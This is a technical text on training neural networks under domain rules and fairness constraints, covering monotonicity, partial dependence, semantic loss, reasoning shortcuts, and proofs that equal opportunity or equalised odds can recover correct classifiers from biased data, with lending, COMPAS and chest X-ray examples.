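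A monotonicity constraint can prevent a model from using a spurious correlation in the wrong direction. In Wang and Gupta's invented example, biased hiring records lead a model to mark down applicants with long careers, and the constraint prevents this. But the model could still learn to discriminate by age through another input. If the test records contain the same bias, the constraint may also lower measured accuracy. The method needs inputs with a natural order, so it does not apply directly to the pixels of an X-ray.

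### Steering the average response

Sometimes an expert knows the approximate formula for an effect as well as its direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, published in July 2026, introduced a way to use such knowledge. *Partial dependence* is a model's average prediction when one input is set to the same value for everyone and the other inputs keep their recorded values:

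PD(z) = (1/N) × [f(x₁, z) + f(x₂, z) + … + f(x_N, z)]

For concrete, they assumed that strength grows with the logarithm of age, so the partial dependence should follow h(age) = a × ln(age) + b, with a and b unknown. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × average squared prediction error + λ × average of (PD(z) − h(z))²

An expert specifies the shape of the curve, and the program fits its parameters, a and b, to the data. The program then trains the network to match both the data and the curve. At regular intervals, it pauses training to refit a and b to the network's current partial dependence.

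The benefit depends heavily on the points at which the two curves are compared. Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on the 706 older samples. Comparing the curves only at ages in the training data brought little or no benefit. Comparing them at evenly spaced ages across the whole range brought the error close to that of networks trained on concrete of all ages. The rule helped under distribution shift because it also applied where there were no data. In other experiments, the method still worked when the formula was inaccurate but reasonably close to the true one.

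The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each point on the curve requires a prediction for every training example. With 100 examples and 256 points, one full comparison takes 25,600 predictions, though using a random subset of examples can reduce this. Opposite effects also cancel in an average. If a higher exam score raises the predicted chance of admission by 10 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 4 for the rest, the partial dependence rises by 3 points. This model would satisfy a rule about the average but violate Wang and Gupta's rule.

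### Causal effects and explanations

The response that a model learns may reflect a correlation instead of a cause. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, give the example of predicting body mass index from data on keen runners, who eat a lot but stay slim. A network may learn that eating more lowers body mass, which fails for people who don't run. If g describes the known effect of an input t, their penalty is

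average of max(0, |∂f/∂t − g′(t)| − ε)

Here ∂f/∂t is the slope of the model's output as t changes and the other inputs stay fixed, g′ is the slope of the known effect, and ε is a tolerance. For example, the slope for calorie intake should be positive.

This formula covers direct effects only. Owning a dog may lower someone's body mass through extra walking, but should have no effect once the model includes how far the person walks as an input. Matching the total effect requires knowing which inputs lie on the path from cause to outcome and how they respond to the cause. Kancheti and colleagues also assume that the expert's knowledge is correct.

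On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, the domain rule required race to have no direct effect on the network's prediction. For the African American category, that effect's measured departure from zero fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. The network could still use other inputs that are correlated with race.

A rule that certain inputs have no effect is also a constraint on explanations. One simple explanation of a prediction is the list of slopes, which shows the inputs to which the prediction is most sensitive. Setting g′ to zero and dropping the tolerance gives the penalty

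average of the sum of |∂f/∂xᵢ| over the forbidden inputs i

One example of a domain rule is that pixels outside the lungs should not affect a diagnosis of pneumonia. According to Kancheti and colleagues, rules of this form were already in use in 2017.

But an input can decide the prediction even when the output's slope with respect to it is near zero. Suppose a model codes a group as x = 0 or x = 1 and its output is 1/(1 + e^(−50(x − 0.5))). At both values the slope is below one billionth, so the penalty is almost zero, yet changing the group moves the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The penalty reflects only the effect of small changes around the recorded values, so a developer should also switch the input from one value to another and measure how much the output changes.

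Another requirement is that explanations not differ by group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write it as

P(E | x, A = a) = P(E | x, A = b)

where E is the explanation and x contains the inputs relevant to the task. Two loan applicants with the same finances might both be approved, for instance, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them because of their group. All three fairness criteria can hold in such a case. Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes a method of their own that penalises these differences during training.

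### Logical rules as a loss

Logical rules state which combinations of predictions are possible, for example that a patient has exactly one of three diagnoses. Logic treats a statement as true or false, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities and calculate the chance that random draws from them would satisfy the rule. The *semantic loss* is

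−log P(the rule holds)

If the three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance of drawing exactly one is 0.684 and the loss is 0.38. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance is 0.375 and the loss is 0.98. The loss is zero whenever the model gives one diagnosis a probability of 1 and the others 0, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

The loss requires no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled examples. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the loss raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. It made no difference when every image had a label. The calculation adds up the probabilities of every combination that satisfies the rule, which is easy for three diagnoses but can be very slow for complicated rules.

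*Logic Tensor Networks* use fuzzy logic instead, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the version that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend, the basic formulas are

- not P: 1 − p
- P and Q: pq
- P or Q: p + q − pq
- if P then Q: 1 − p + pq

If a network gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "stop" 0.3, the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" has a truth score of 0.37. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the rules as true as possible. This approach can express rules about whole classes of objects and the relations between them, but the score depends on how the developer writes the rule. "P" and "P and P" mean the same thing, yet if the network gives P 0.8, their scores are 0.8 and 0.64. Semantic loss gives logically equivalent rules the same score.

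### Guaranteed and approximate rules

A logical constraint is satisfied by design only if the model's structure makes a violation impossible. A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid, using a semantic loss that penalized outputs that did not form a path. The share of test predictions that formed a valid path rose from 7.0% to 69.9%. In a second task, predicting how people rank four types of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the penalty, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings broke the rule.

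DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, does provide a guarantee. A network first estimates the probability of each combination of *concepts* c, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed layer of rules then calculates the probability of each label y:

P(y | image) = sum over c of P(c | image) × P(y | c, rules)

The last factor is zero for any label that contradicts the rules, so the system cannot recognise a pedestrian with certainty and still predict "go". Wang and Gupta's curves and the specially structured networks for monotonic and convex functions that *Sensitivity Direction Learning* lists also guarantee that the rules they encode are followed.

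Methods that guarantee the model obeys a rule restrict the choice of model and can require much more computation. They also allow no exceptions, so the model obeys a mistaken rule even when the training data contradict it. A training penalty for breaking the rule works with almost any network and allows exceptions, but the developer has to measure how often the finished model breaks the rule.

### Making the premise false

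A model can satisfy "if P then Q" by predicting that P is false. In the pedestrian example, let p be the network's probability for "pedestrian" and q its probability for "stop", and suppose q is 0.3. The rule's degree of truth is 1 − p + pq. It rises at a rate of 1 − q, or 0.7, as p falls, and at a rate of p as q rises.

| Pedestrian (p) | Truth of the rule | Gain rate from lowering p | Gain rate from raising q |
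|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

When the network assigns a fairly high probability p to a pedestrian being present, the rule mainly raises the probability q of stopping, but when the network is unsure, the rule does more to lower p. At p = 0 the rule is fully satisfied even if the car drives on. Semantic loss has the same problem, because the probability that "if P then Q" holds is also 1 − p + pq.

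Averaging over many cases hides this failure, because a case with a false premise counts as fully satisfying the rule. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three cases. The premise is false in one and true in the other two, where the conclusion has truth values of 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.83 over all three cases, but 0.75 over the two to which the rule applies. If 98 of 100 cases had a false premise and the other two kept these values, the average would be 0.995.

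One remedy is to average only over cases where the rule's premise holds. This requires knowing in advance whether it holds, for example from a recorded age, because the selection is a yes-or-no step that gradient descent cannot adjust. If the network has to recognise the premise itself, labels for the premise help because failing to detect a labelled pedestrian then increases the prediction error, but someone has to provide those labels.

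### Reasoning shortcuts

A model that always obeys its rules can still give its internal concepts the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, it does not require a spurious correlation in the data.

Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". Of the four possible scenes, one means "go" and three mean "stop". The network can confuse the three "stop" scenes with each other and still get every label right. It can interpret them in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, only one of which gives "pedestrian" and "red light" their intended meanings. It might classify every pedestrian as a red light, for example. If a developer then reuses these concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore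 red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might ignore pedestrians too.

Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks to train models to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. Between 83% and 100% of the models that learned to add almost perfectly had acquired a reasoning shortcut. DeepProbLog's guarantee did not prevent this because it covers the step from concepts to labels, not the step from images to concepts.

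One remedy is to make the network recognise each concept separately, for example by using the same small network for each digit. This eliminated the reasoning shortcuts in the addition task. In the driving example, it would leave only the intended meanings, provided all four scenes appear in the training data. If pedestrians appear only at red lights in that data, a detector that never reports a pedestrian still gets every label right, but the car would drive on when someone crosses at a green light.

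The same thing happened when the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. Even with separate recognition, semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits (on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms). They tested several further remedies:

- **Labels for some concepts.** These identify the intended meanings directly, but annotation is expensive. On their own they raised the digit score to 21.5 for semantic loss and left it near zero for the other two methods.
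- **A penalty for using concept values unevenly.** This needs no labels, but it conflicts with the data when some concepts are rare. Combined with concept labels, it raised the digit score to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 41.5 for semantic loss.
- **Reconstructing the image from the concepts.** This discourages the network from merging different digits, but requires a second network and is difficult for complex images. On its own it did not help.
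- **A second task that uses the same concepts.** In a separate test, learning to multiply as well as add raised the digit scores of all three methods above 98. It requires a suitable second task with its own labels.

The problem also appeared in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to choose actions based on 21 concepts. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. With the labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 but the action score fell to 68.2. Marconato and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no general method existed for avoiding reasoning shortcuts.

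## Proofs about learning the right classifier from biased data

A fairness constraint reduces the choice of models, so it can never lower the smallest error achievable on the training data. But if those data are biased, the model that fits them best may be wrong for the people it will be used on, and a constraint that excludes this model can improve accuracy for them. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that in a simplified setting, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the equal opportunity constraint on the biased data is the best possible classifier for the true population.

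### Blum and Stangl's model

The population consists of an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the total. Each group has its own best possible classifier, and the model may use group membership as an input. I.e., the "right classifier" is a pair of rules, one for each group. (If one rule suited both groups, a developer could learn it from A's data alone.)

The right classifier accepts the same share p of each group. It disagrees with the true label for a share η < 1/2 of people in each group, and this share is the same among those it accepts and those it rejects. The disagreement comes from real outcomes rather than recording errors, since some applicants who look creditworthy will default whatever rule a lender uses.

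The records for group A are a fair sample of that group, but those for group B have two faults. Each truly positive member of B stays in the data with probability β₊, and each truly negative member with probability β₋. Of the positives that stay, a share ν are mislabeled as negative. Both faults occur at random, regardless of the person's other features.

Suppose a lender has data on 3,000 people in A and 1,000 in B. The right classifier accepts half of each group, and the noise is 20%. The table gives the true numbers, then B's recorded numbers if four-fifths of its positives were missing or if four-fifths were mislabeled.

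| | A | B, true | B, positives missing | B, positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should accept, positive | 1,200 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Should accept, negative | 300 | 100 | 100 | 420 |
| Should reject, positive | 300 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Should reject, negative | 1,200 | 400 | 400 | 480 |

When positives are missing, the records of people in B whom the model should accept contain 80 positives and 100 negatives, so a model trained without constraints rejects everyone in B. Only 17% of B's records are positive, compared with 50% of A's, although the two groups actually repay equally often. Membership of B is therefore spuriously correlated with default, and the model uses it as a shortcut. The harm is visible only in the true population, where accuracy for B falls from 80% to 50%.

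Equal opportunity rules out this shortcut. On the biased records, the right classifier recognises 1,200 of A's 1,500 positives and 80 of B's 100. Both rates are 80%, so it satisfies the constraint. A model that rejects everyone in B recognises none of B's positives. It could satisfy the constraint only by recognising none of A's positives either, which would mean rejecting everyone in A.

| Rule | Errors in A's records | Errors in B's records | Satisfies equal opportunity |
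|---|---|---|---|
| Right classifier | 600 | 120 | Yes |
| Right for A, reject everyone in B | 600 | 100 | No |
| Reject everyone | 1,500 | 100 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 1,500 | 500 | Yes |

Rejecting everyone would add 900 errors in A and remove 20 in B, so constrained training produces the right classifier. The developer doesn't need to know how many positives are missing.

### The theorem and its proof

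In general, the right classifier has the lowest error on the biased data among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity there, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The upper inequality holds when the right classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than rejecting everyone would. In the example, its left side is 0.44. Multiplying that by the 2,000 people the model should accept gives 880, the difference between the 900 extra errors and the 20 saved. The lower inequality holds when the right classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than accepting everyone would.

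The proof first shows that the right classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The bias removes or mislabels B's positives at the same rate everywhere, so the share of them that the right classifier accepts stays the same.

A competing rule can differ from the right classifier by rejecting people it should accept, by accepting people it should reject, or by doing both within one group. A rule that does both makes avoidable errors. In the example, four people who should be rejected include 0.8 positives on average, as many as one person who should be accepted. Rejecting those four and accepting that one leaves the recognition rate for positives unchanged and removes three errors on average. The same is true in B's biased records, counting people as they were before any went missing. Repeating such swaps leaves only rules that differ from the right classifier in one direction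 within each group, and equal opportunity then forces both groups to differ in the same direction and to the same extent.

The number of errors changes linearly with that extent, so the minimum must be at one end of the range. The only candidates are the right classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone, and the two inequalities ensure that the right classifier makes the fewest errors.

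These conditions can hold even under severe bias if group A is large and the noise is low. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below one-third, the conditions hold for any amount of missing or mislabelled data, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain. They fail more easily when the groups are equally large. With 2,000 people in each group, 40% noise and the same loss of four-fifths of B's positives, rejecting everyone in A would add only 200 errors, while rejecting everyone in B would save 280. Constrained training therefore rejects all 4,000 people and is correct for 50% of them. Unconstrained training would still have learned the right classifier for A and been correct for 55%, so the constraint makes the result worse here.

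### Equalised odds, demographic parity and reweighting

Other corrections work for only some of these faults. One is *reweighting*, which counts B's recorded positives more heavily until the ratio of positives to negatives in B matches the ratio in A. The table shows which methods can recover the right classifier. For the three fairness criteria, "Yes" holds only under certain conditions on the noise and group sizes.

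| | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalised odds fails when positives are mislabelled as negatives because correct alarms are counted as false ones, as in the hospital with missed diagnoses. In the lending example, the right classifier's apparent false-alarm rate is 47% in group B (420 of 900) and 20% in group A, so equalised odds excludes it. If positives are missing from the data rather than mislabelled, the apparent rate is 20% in both groups, and equalised odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity. There is a causal argument for preferring equalised odds in other settings, but it does not help when one group's labels are wrong.

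Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. With four-fifths of B's positives missing, the right classifier accepts 180 of B's 600 records, or 30%, compared with 50% in A, so requiring parity on these records rules it out. Parity does not involve labels, so a developer could avoid this problem by measuring acceptance rates on an unlabelled sample of the real population. The right classifier accepts half of each group there, and a classifier that rejected everyone in B would again have to reject everyone in A to satisfy parity.

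Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations when positives are mislabelled, but this appears to be a mistake. Changing a label does not change who is in the data, so the right classifier still accepts 50% of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived recovery conditions for demographic parity. For mislabelling alone these reduce to

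1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

which is also the condition for equal opportunity. The example satisfies it, with 0.6 on the left and 0.32 on the right. Their theorem is meant to cover missing records as well, but its proof takes the acceptance rates to be the same before and after the bias. That is true for mislabelling and false for missing positives, as the drop from 50% to 30% shows.

Reweighting works when either fault occurs alone. When positives are missing, B's records contain 100 positives and 500 negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 5 to match the even split in A. Among the people the model should accept, the weighted count is then 400 positives to 100 negatives. When positives are mislabelled, the weight is 9 and the weighted count is 720 positives to 420 negatives.

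Missing records and wrong labels can offset each other, leaving a group's share of positive labels unchanged. Blum and Stangl's example has no noise and 25% positives in each group, so if group B has 800 people, 200 are positive. If two-thirds of the negatives go missing and half of the positives are labelled negative, 400 records remain, 100 of them with a positive label. The share is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But the 200 people the model should accept are now split evenly between positive and negative labels, and slightly more mislabelling would lead the model to reject them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the right classifier in this case.

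Mislabelling also does more damage than missing data when training is unconstrained. With 20% noise, the model rejects everyone in B only if more than 75% of B's positives are missing, but mislabelling 38% of them is enough, because each mislabelled case removes a positive and adds a negative. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), mislabelling positives in the disadvantaged group also affected equal opportunity considerably more than under-representation did. With 20% of that group's positives mislabelled, leaving the group out of the training set was better for equal opportunity than including it. Leaving a group out can only work where a rule learned from one group suits the other, which Blum and Stangl's model does not assume.

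### Bias that preserves the order of scores

Sharma and Deshpande found a different proof, which explains why so severe a bias can be reversible. Let s be the true probability that a person in B with certain features is positive. After Blum and Stangl's bias, the share of positives among the records with those features is

s′ = (1 − ν)s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β₋/β₊

In the example with missing positives, c is 5. People whose true probability is 0.8 appear to be at 0.44, and those at 0.2 appear to be at 0.05. Unconstrained training uses a cut-off of one half, so it rejects them all. But a higher s always gives a higher s′, so the bias does not change the ranking, and any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.44 would give the right decisions for B.

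*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) states that an equal opportunity constraint, like demographic parity in the earlier example, moves the cut-offs by an amount that depends on its multiplier λ. With four-fifths of B's positives missing, one suitable value of λ gives cut-offs of 0.33 for B and 0.52 for A. B's cut-off moves much further because B has so few recorded positives. In both groups, the new cut-off separates the people the model should accept from the rest. Sharma and Deshpande prove that equal opportunity recovers the right classifier if and only if Blum and Stangl's two inequalities hold.

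Their argument also allows the noise to differ from person to person, as long as it stays below a maximum, which then replaces η in the inequalities. Here they assume that the two groups have equal shares of positives, but that is not quite enough. Suppose the noise is 10% in A and 20% in B, and the right classifier accepts half of each group. Then half of each group is positive, but the right classifier recognises 90% of A's positives and only 80% of B's, so equal opportunity would exclude it even on perfect data.

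Several other kinds of bias preserve the order of scores, including random mislabelling in both directions and repeated rounds of Blum and Stangl's bias. But preserving the order isn't enough, because the constraint must also mean the same thing on the biased data as on the true population. Suppose that B's records are complete but 50 of its 500 negatives are labelled positive, and that the right classifier accepts ten of those 50. The classifier then appears to recognise 410 of 550 positives in B, or 75%, instead of the true 80%, so equal opportunity excludes it.

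Sharma and Deshpande also prove a version for any data distribution and any family of models. It requires the best model in the family to satisfy equal opportunity and to remain the best when the true probabilities change by a proportion of up to about ε. It also limits the bias much more tightly, since β₊ must lie within a factor of 1 ± ε of β₋. With ε = 0.05 and no missing negatives, at least 95% of the positives would have to remain, compared with 20% in the lending example. This version therefore covers heavy losses only if positives and negatives go missing at nearly the same rate.

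### A geometric account

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, ask which biases a given constraint can remove. They assume that a model's average error within each group is the same in the training data and the target population, and that only the groups' shares differ. They plot each model as a point, with its majority-group error on one axis and its minority-group error on the other. Unconstrained training picks the point with the lowest average error, weighted by each group's share of the training data. If the target population has different shares, another point may be better.

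Requiring equal errors restricts the choice to models on a diagonal line, where the groups' weights don't affect the average error. For example, a model with a 15% error in both groups has an average error of 15% whatever the groups' sizes. Constrained training therefore picks the same model from biased data as it would from representative data. If the best model for the target population lies on the line, training finds it, however few minority examples there are.

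If the best model is not on the line, the constraint may help or harm. Suppose an unconstrained model has an error of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and the constrained model has 18% in both. The averages are equal when the majority makes up

(30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 60%

of the target population. Above 60%, enforcing parity lowers overall accuracy, and below 60% it raises it. Parity is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when the minority is only slightly under-represented in the training data, because there is then little bias to correct and the usual cost of the constraint remains.

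The same reasoning applies to equalised odds. A model that satisfies it has one miss rate and one false-alarm rate for everybody, so its average error is

share of positives × miss rate + share of negatives × false-alarm rate

Under equalised odds, the groups' sizes again don't matter, but the overall share of positives does. The constraint can correct for a change of any size in the mix of groups among the positives and among the negatives. A change in the overall share of positives is harmless only if it is too small to alter which model is best. Maity and colleagues prove that the constraint recovers the best model if and only if that model is still the best under the part of the bias that the constraint cannot correct. They assume that the best model for the target population satisfies the constraint and that the developer may use randomised classifiers.

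This explains both lending examples. With 20% noise, the missing positives reduce the overall share of positives from 50% to 44%. The right classifier is wrong on 20% of the records and rejecting everyone is wrong on 44%, so the right classifier still has the lower error rate. In the example with equal groups and 40% noise, the share of positives falls to 37.5%. Rejecting everyone is then wrong on 37.5% of the records, while the right classifier is wrong on 40%. Maity and colleagues give a geometric example of the same failure, in which enforcing fairness reduces accuracy on the target population even though the best model for that population is fair.

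### Simulations and the COMPAS test

In simulations with two features, Maity and colleagues reduced the smaller group's share of the training data from 50% to 2%, keeping positives and negatives equally common, and tested the models on an evenly balanced population. Over 100 runs, the accuracy of models trained with equalised odds barely changed, as the theory predicts. Unconstrained models did worse whenever the training data were unbalanced. At a 2% share, they misclassified everyone in one of the four combinations of group and label, lowering their accuracy to about 75%. They did worst at 10%, where the minority was still too small for the models to learn properly but large enough to worsen their decisions for everyone else.

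The researchers also used real records from the COMPAS dataset to predict reoffending, dividing defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. They trained logistic regression models with the reductions method, once with a tight limit on violations of equalised odds and once with a limit so loose that it had no effect. Each of the 100 runs used a new random split of the data. They tested every model on records like those in the training set and on a subsample in which the four groups were the same size and the share of reoffenders was unchanged.

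| Accuracy on COMPAS | Balanced test data | Test data like the training set |
|---|---|---|
| With equalised odds | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| Without | 0.634 | 0.668 |

The constraint gained 1.8 percentage points on the balanced data and lost 0.8 points on the other test set. The changes were smaller on the Adult census data, where it again gained on the balanced data, by 0.4 points (0.852 against 0.848), and lost 0.4 points on the other test set (0.843 against 0.847).

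These results support the theory's prediction that a constraint can look harmful on biased test data but still help on the target population. They are weaker evidence that it would help in practice, because the researchers built the balanced test set to have exactly the kind of shift that equalised odds can correct, and no court deals with a population in which the four groups are equally large. The test also treats the recorded labels as correct, so it provides no evidence about mislabelling. Maity and colleagues advise developers to check whether a constraint improves performance on the population they care about.

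### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that both groups have equal shares of positives matters because of the noise. If the right classifier in the lending example accepted only a quarter of B, and all the records were complete and correct, it would accept 200 of B's 350 positives, or 57%, compared with 80% in A. Satisfying equal opportunity with the fewest extra errors would mean accepting 400 more people from B, of whom 320 would default. This would add 240 errors to the original 800 and lower accuracy from 80% to 74%. Without noise, the right classifier would accept every positive in both groups, and the difference in shares would not matter. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption for some settings, such as offences that two groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often.

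*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, November 2026) gives a counterexample in which the noise differs between groups. Two groups are of equal size, each half positive, and a model sees a single signal about each person but not the person's group. The signal is always right in one group and right 80% of the time in the other, so following it gives an error of 10%. Equalised odds forbids this because the error rates would differ between groups. The only rules that satisfy it ignore the signal and are wrong half the time. If the signal were right 90% of the time in both groups, the constraint would not increase the error. A model that knew the group could reduce its error to 20% under the constraint by deliberately making mistakes in the group with the reliable signal. Equalised odds can therefore increase error even when the groups have equal shares of positives, if the available features describe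 one group better than the other.

The bias also has to be unrelated to the features. If B's missing positives all came from the people the model should accept, perhaps because the strongest applicants went to another lender, the records would contain 80 positives among those people and all 100 among the rest. The right classifier would then appear to accept 80 of B's 180 recorded positives, or 44%, and equal opportunity would exclude it.

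Such patterns are likely when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the observed gap between groups can then differ from the true gap, so a model could satisfy a constraint on the records and violate it in reality. A constraint can also affect which data arrive next. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) analyses a method that corrects biased estimates as new people arrive. It proves that if a fairness constraint causes the method to over-select a group, more people have to arrive before the estimates reach the same accuracy.

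Group A's records do not have to be perfect, but they must be good enough that the shortcut adds many errors. If a tenth of A's positives were missing at random, rejecting everyone in A would still add 780 errors, and the right classifier would have a much lower error. If four-fifths were missing, as in B, rejecting everyone would have the lowest error in both groups. It would also satisfy equal opportunity, because that constraint only compares the groups and so cannot correct a fault they share.

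Finally, the theorems assume unlimited data and a training program that finds the most accurate classifier satisfying the constraint exactly. Training with penalties or smooth substitutes does not guarantee finding that classifier. Small samples are also a problem because the constraint depends on estimated rates. With 100 recorded positives in B, the estimate of the right classifier's recognition rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10, the standard error is 13 points, and forcing the two groups to match exactly would mostly fit chance differences.

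Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested Blum and Stangl's result for equalised odds on limited data. They generated data with three features according to the model, discarded some of B's positives and trained logistic regressions with and without the constraint. They counted how often each regression made the same decision as the right classifier. Getting close to the theoretical result often took a prohibitive amount of data, and the result broke down completely when they relaxed some of its assumptions about the data and the type of bias. In another demonstration, they removed correlations with the sensitive attribute from the features before training. This seemed to improve accuracy when they tested on biased data, but made little difference on unbiased data. In the COMPAS test, by contrast, the benefit didn't show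 up on the biased data, so a developer can't assume that biased test data will give a cautious estimate.

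## Why equal error rates can remove a shortcut, and a test on chest X-rays

The proofs so far concern which patients are missing from the records and which have wrong labels. Makar and D'Amour instead start from how a patient's sex comes to affect an X-ray. Their causal assumptions give a reason to expect equalised odds to remove the shortcut in the pneumonia example. Under these assumptions, a model that satisfies equalised odds has the same average loss whatever the link between sex and disease.

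### Sex and disease as separate causes of the image

Pneumonia and sex both affect what an X-ray looks like. Makar and D'Amour assume that neither causes the other, and that the link between them comes from something else, such as how the images were collected. They also assume that pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X*. Sex does not affect X*, and a good enough model could compute X* from the image. Inferring a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image) is called *anti-causal* prediction.

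If these assumptions hold, the link between sex and disease can vary between populations, but X-rays of patients with the same sex and disease status look the same in every population. Makar and D'Amour consider all such populations with the same overall share of ill patients. These populations differ only in the share of women among the ill and among the healthy.

### Why the average loss stays the same

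The proof resembles Maity and colleagues' argument about average error. Makar and D'Amour apply equalised odds to the model's scores as well as its decisions, so ill women and ill men have the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average loss, R(ill). Healthy women and healthy men likewise share an average loss, R(healthy). With 30% of patients ill, the average loss is

0.3 × R(ill) + 0.7 × R(healthy)

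whatever the proportions of women and men among the ill and among the healthy.

For example, take the 1,000 training patients from the first section, where 90% of the ill are women and 90% of the healthy are men. Suppose the lungs are enough to diagnose nine-tenths of each group, and the rest have ambiguous images. One rule uses sex, and classifies the ambiguous women as ill and the ambiguous men as healthy. The other uses only the lungs, and classifies all ambiguous patients as healthy because 70% of patients are healthy. It misses 10% of the ill in both sexes and has no false positives, so it satisfies equalised odds.

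| Women among the ill, and men among the healthy | Error of the rule that uses sex | Error of the rule that uses only the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training data) | 1% | 3% |
| 50% (no link) | 5% | 3% |
| 10% (link reversed) | 9% | 3% |

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove a related result for populations in which the disease becomes more or less common in either group. A model that satisfied equalised odds still does, as long as ill and healthy members of each group look the same as before, but its average error can change. The lungs-only rule would have an average error of 5% if half of all patients were ill.

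### The cost on the training data

Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best predictor with a constant loss is the one that estimates the probability of disease from X* alone. When sex and disease are unrelated, the other features of the image hold no information about the disease, so no predictor can have a lower loss than this one. Any other predictor with a constant loss therefore does no better when sex and disease are related. The best predictor also satisfies equalised odds, because X* doesn't depend on sex once the diagnosis is given.

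On the training data, this predictor generally has a higher loss than one that also uses sex. In the example, the lungs-only rule makes three times as many errors as the shortcut, and it does better than the shortcut only if the share in the first column falls below 70%. A developer who tests both rules on held-out images from the same collection will therefore prefer the shortcut.

A loss can be constant and still be high, as it is for a coin toss. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the label is strongly linked to gender. A penalty for violating equalised odds reduced the measured violation from 0.243 to 0.001, but average worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 15%, with large differences between runs. Training on a balanced sample left a violation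 of 0.125 but raised worst-group accuracy to 67%.

### Why demographic parity conflicts with the stable predictor

In the training data, the lungs-only rule flags 243 of the 340 women (71%) and 27 of the 660 men (4%), so it violates demographic parity. A model that satisfied parity and flagged the same total number of patients would flag 27% of each sex, or about 92 women and 178 men. Since only 30 of the men are ill, at least 148 of the men it flagged would be healthy, and it would miss at least 178 of the 270 ill women. To flag both sexes at the same rate, it would have to treat being male as evidence of pneumonia, which is the reverse of the original shortcut.

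No other choice of patients avoids the problem. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) cite a general result that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in how common the outcome is between them. Here that difference is 75 percentage points, so at least one sex would have an error rate above 37%.

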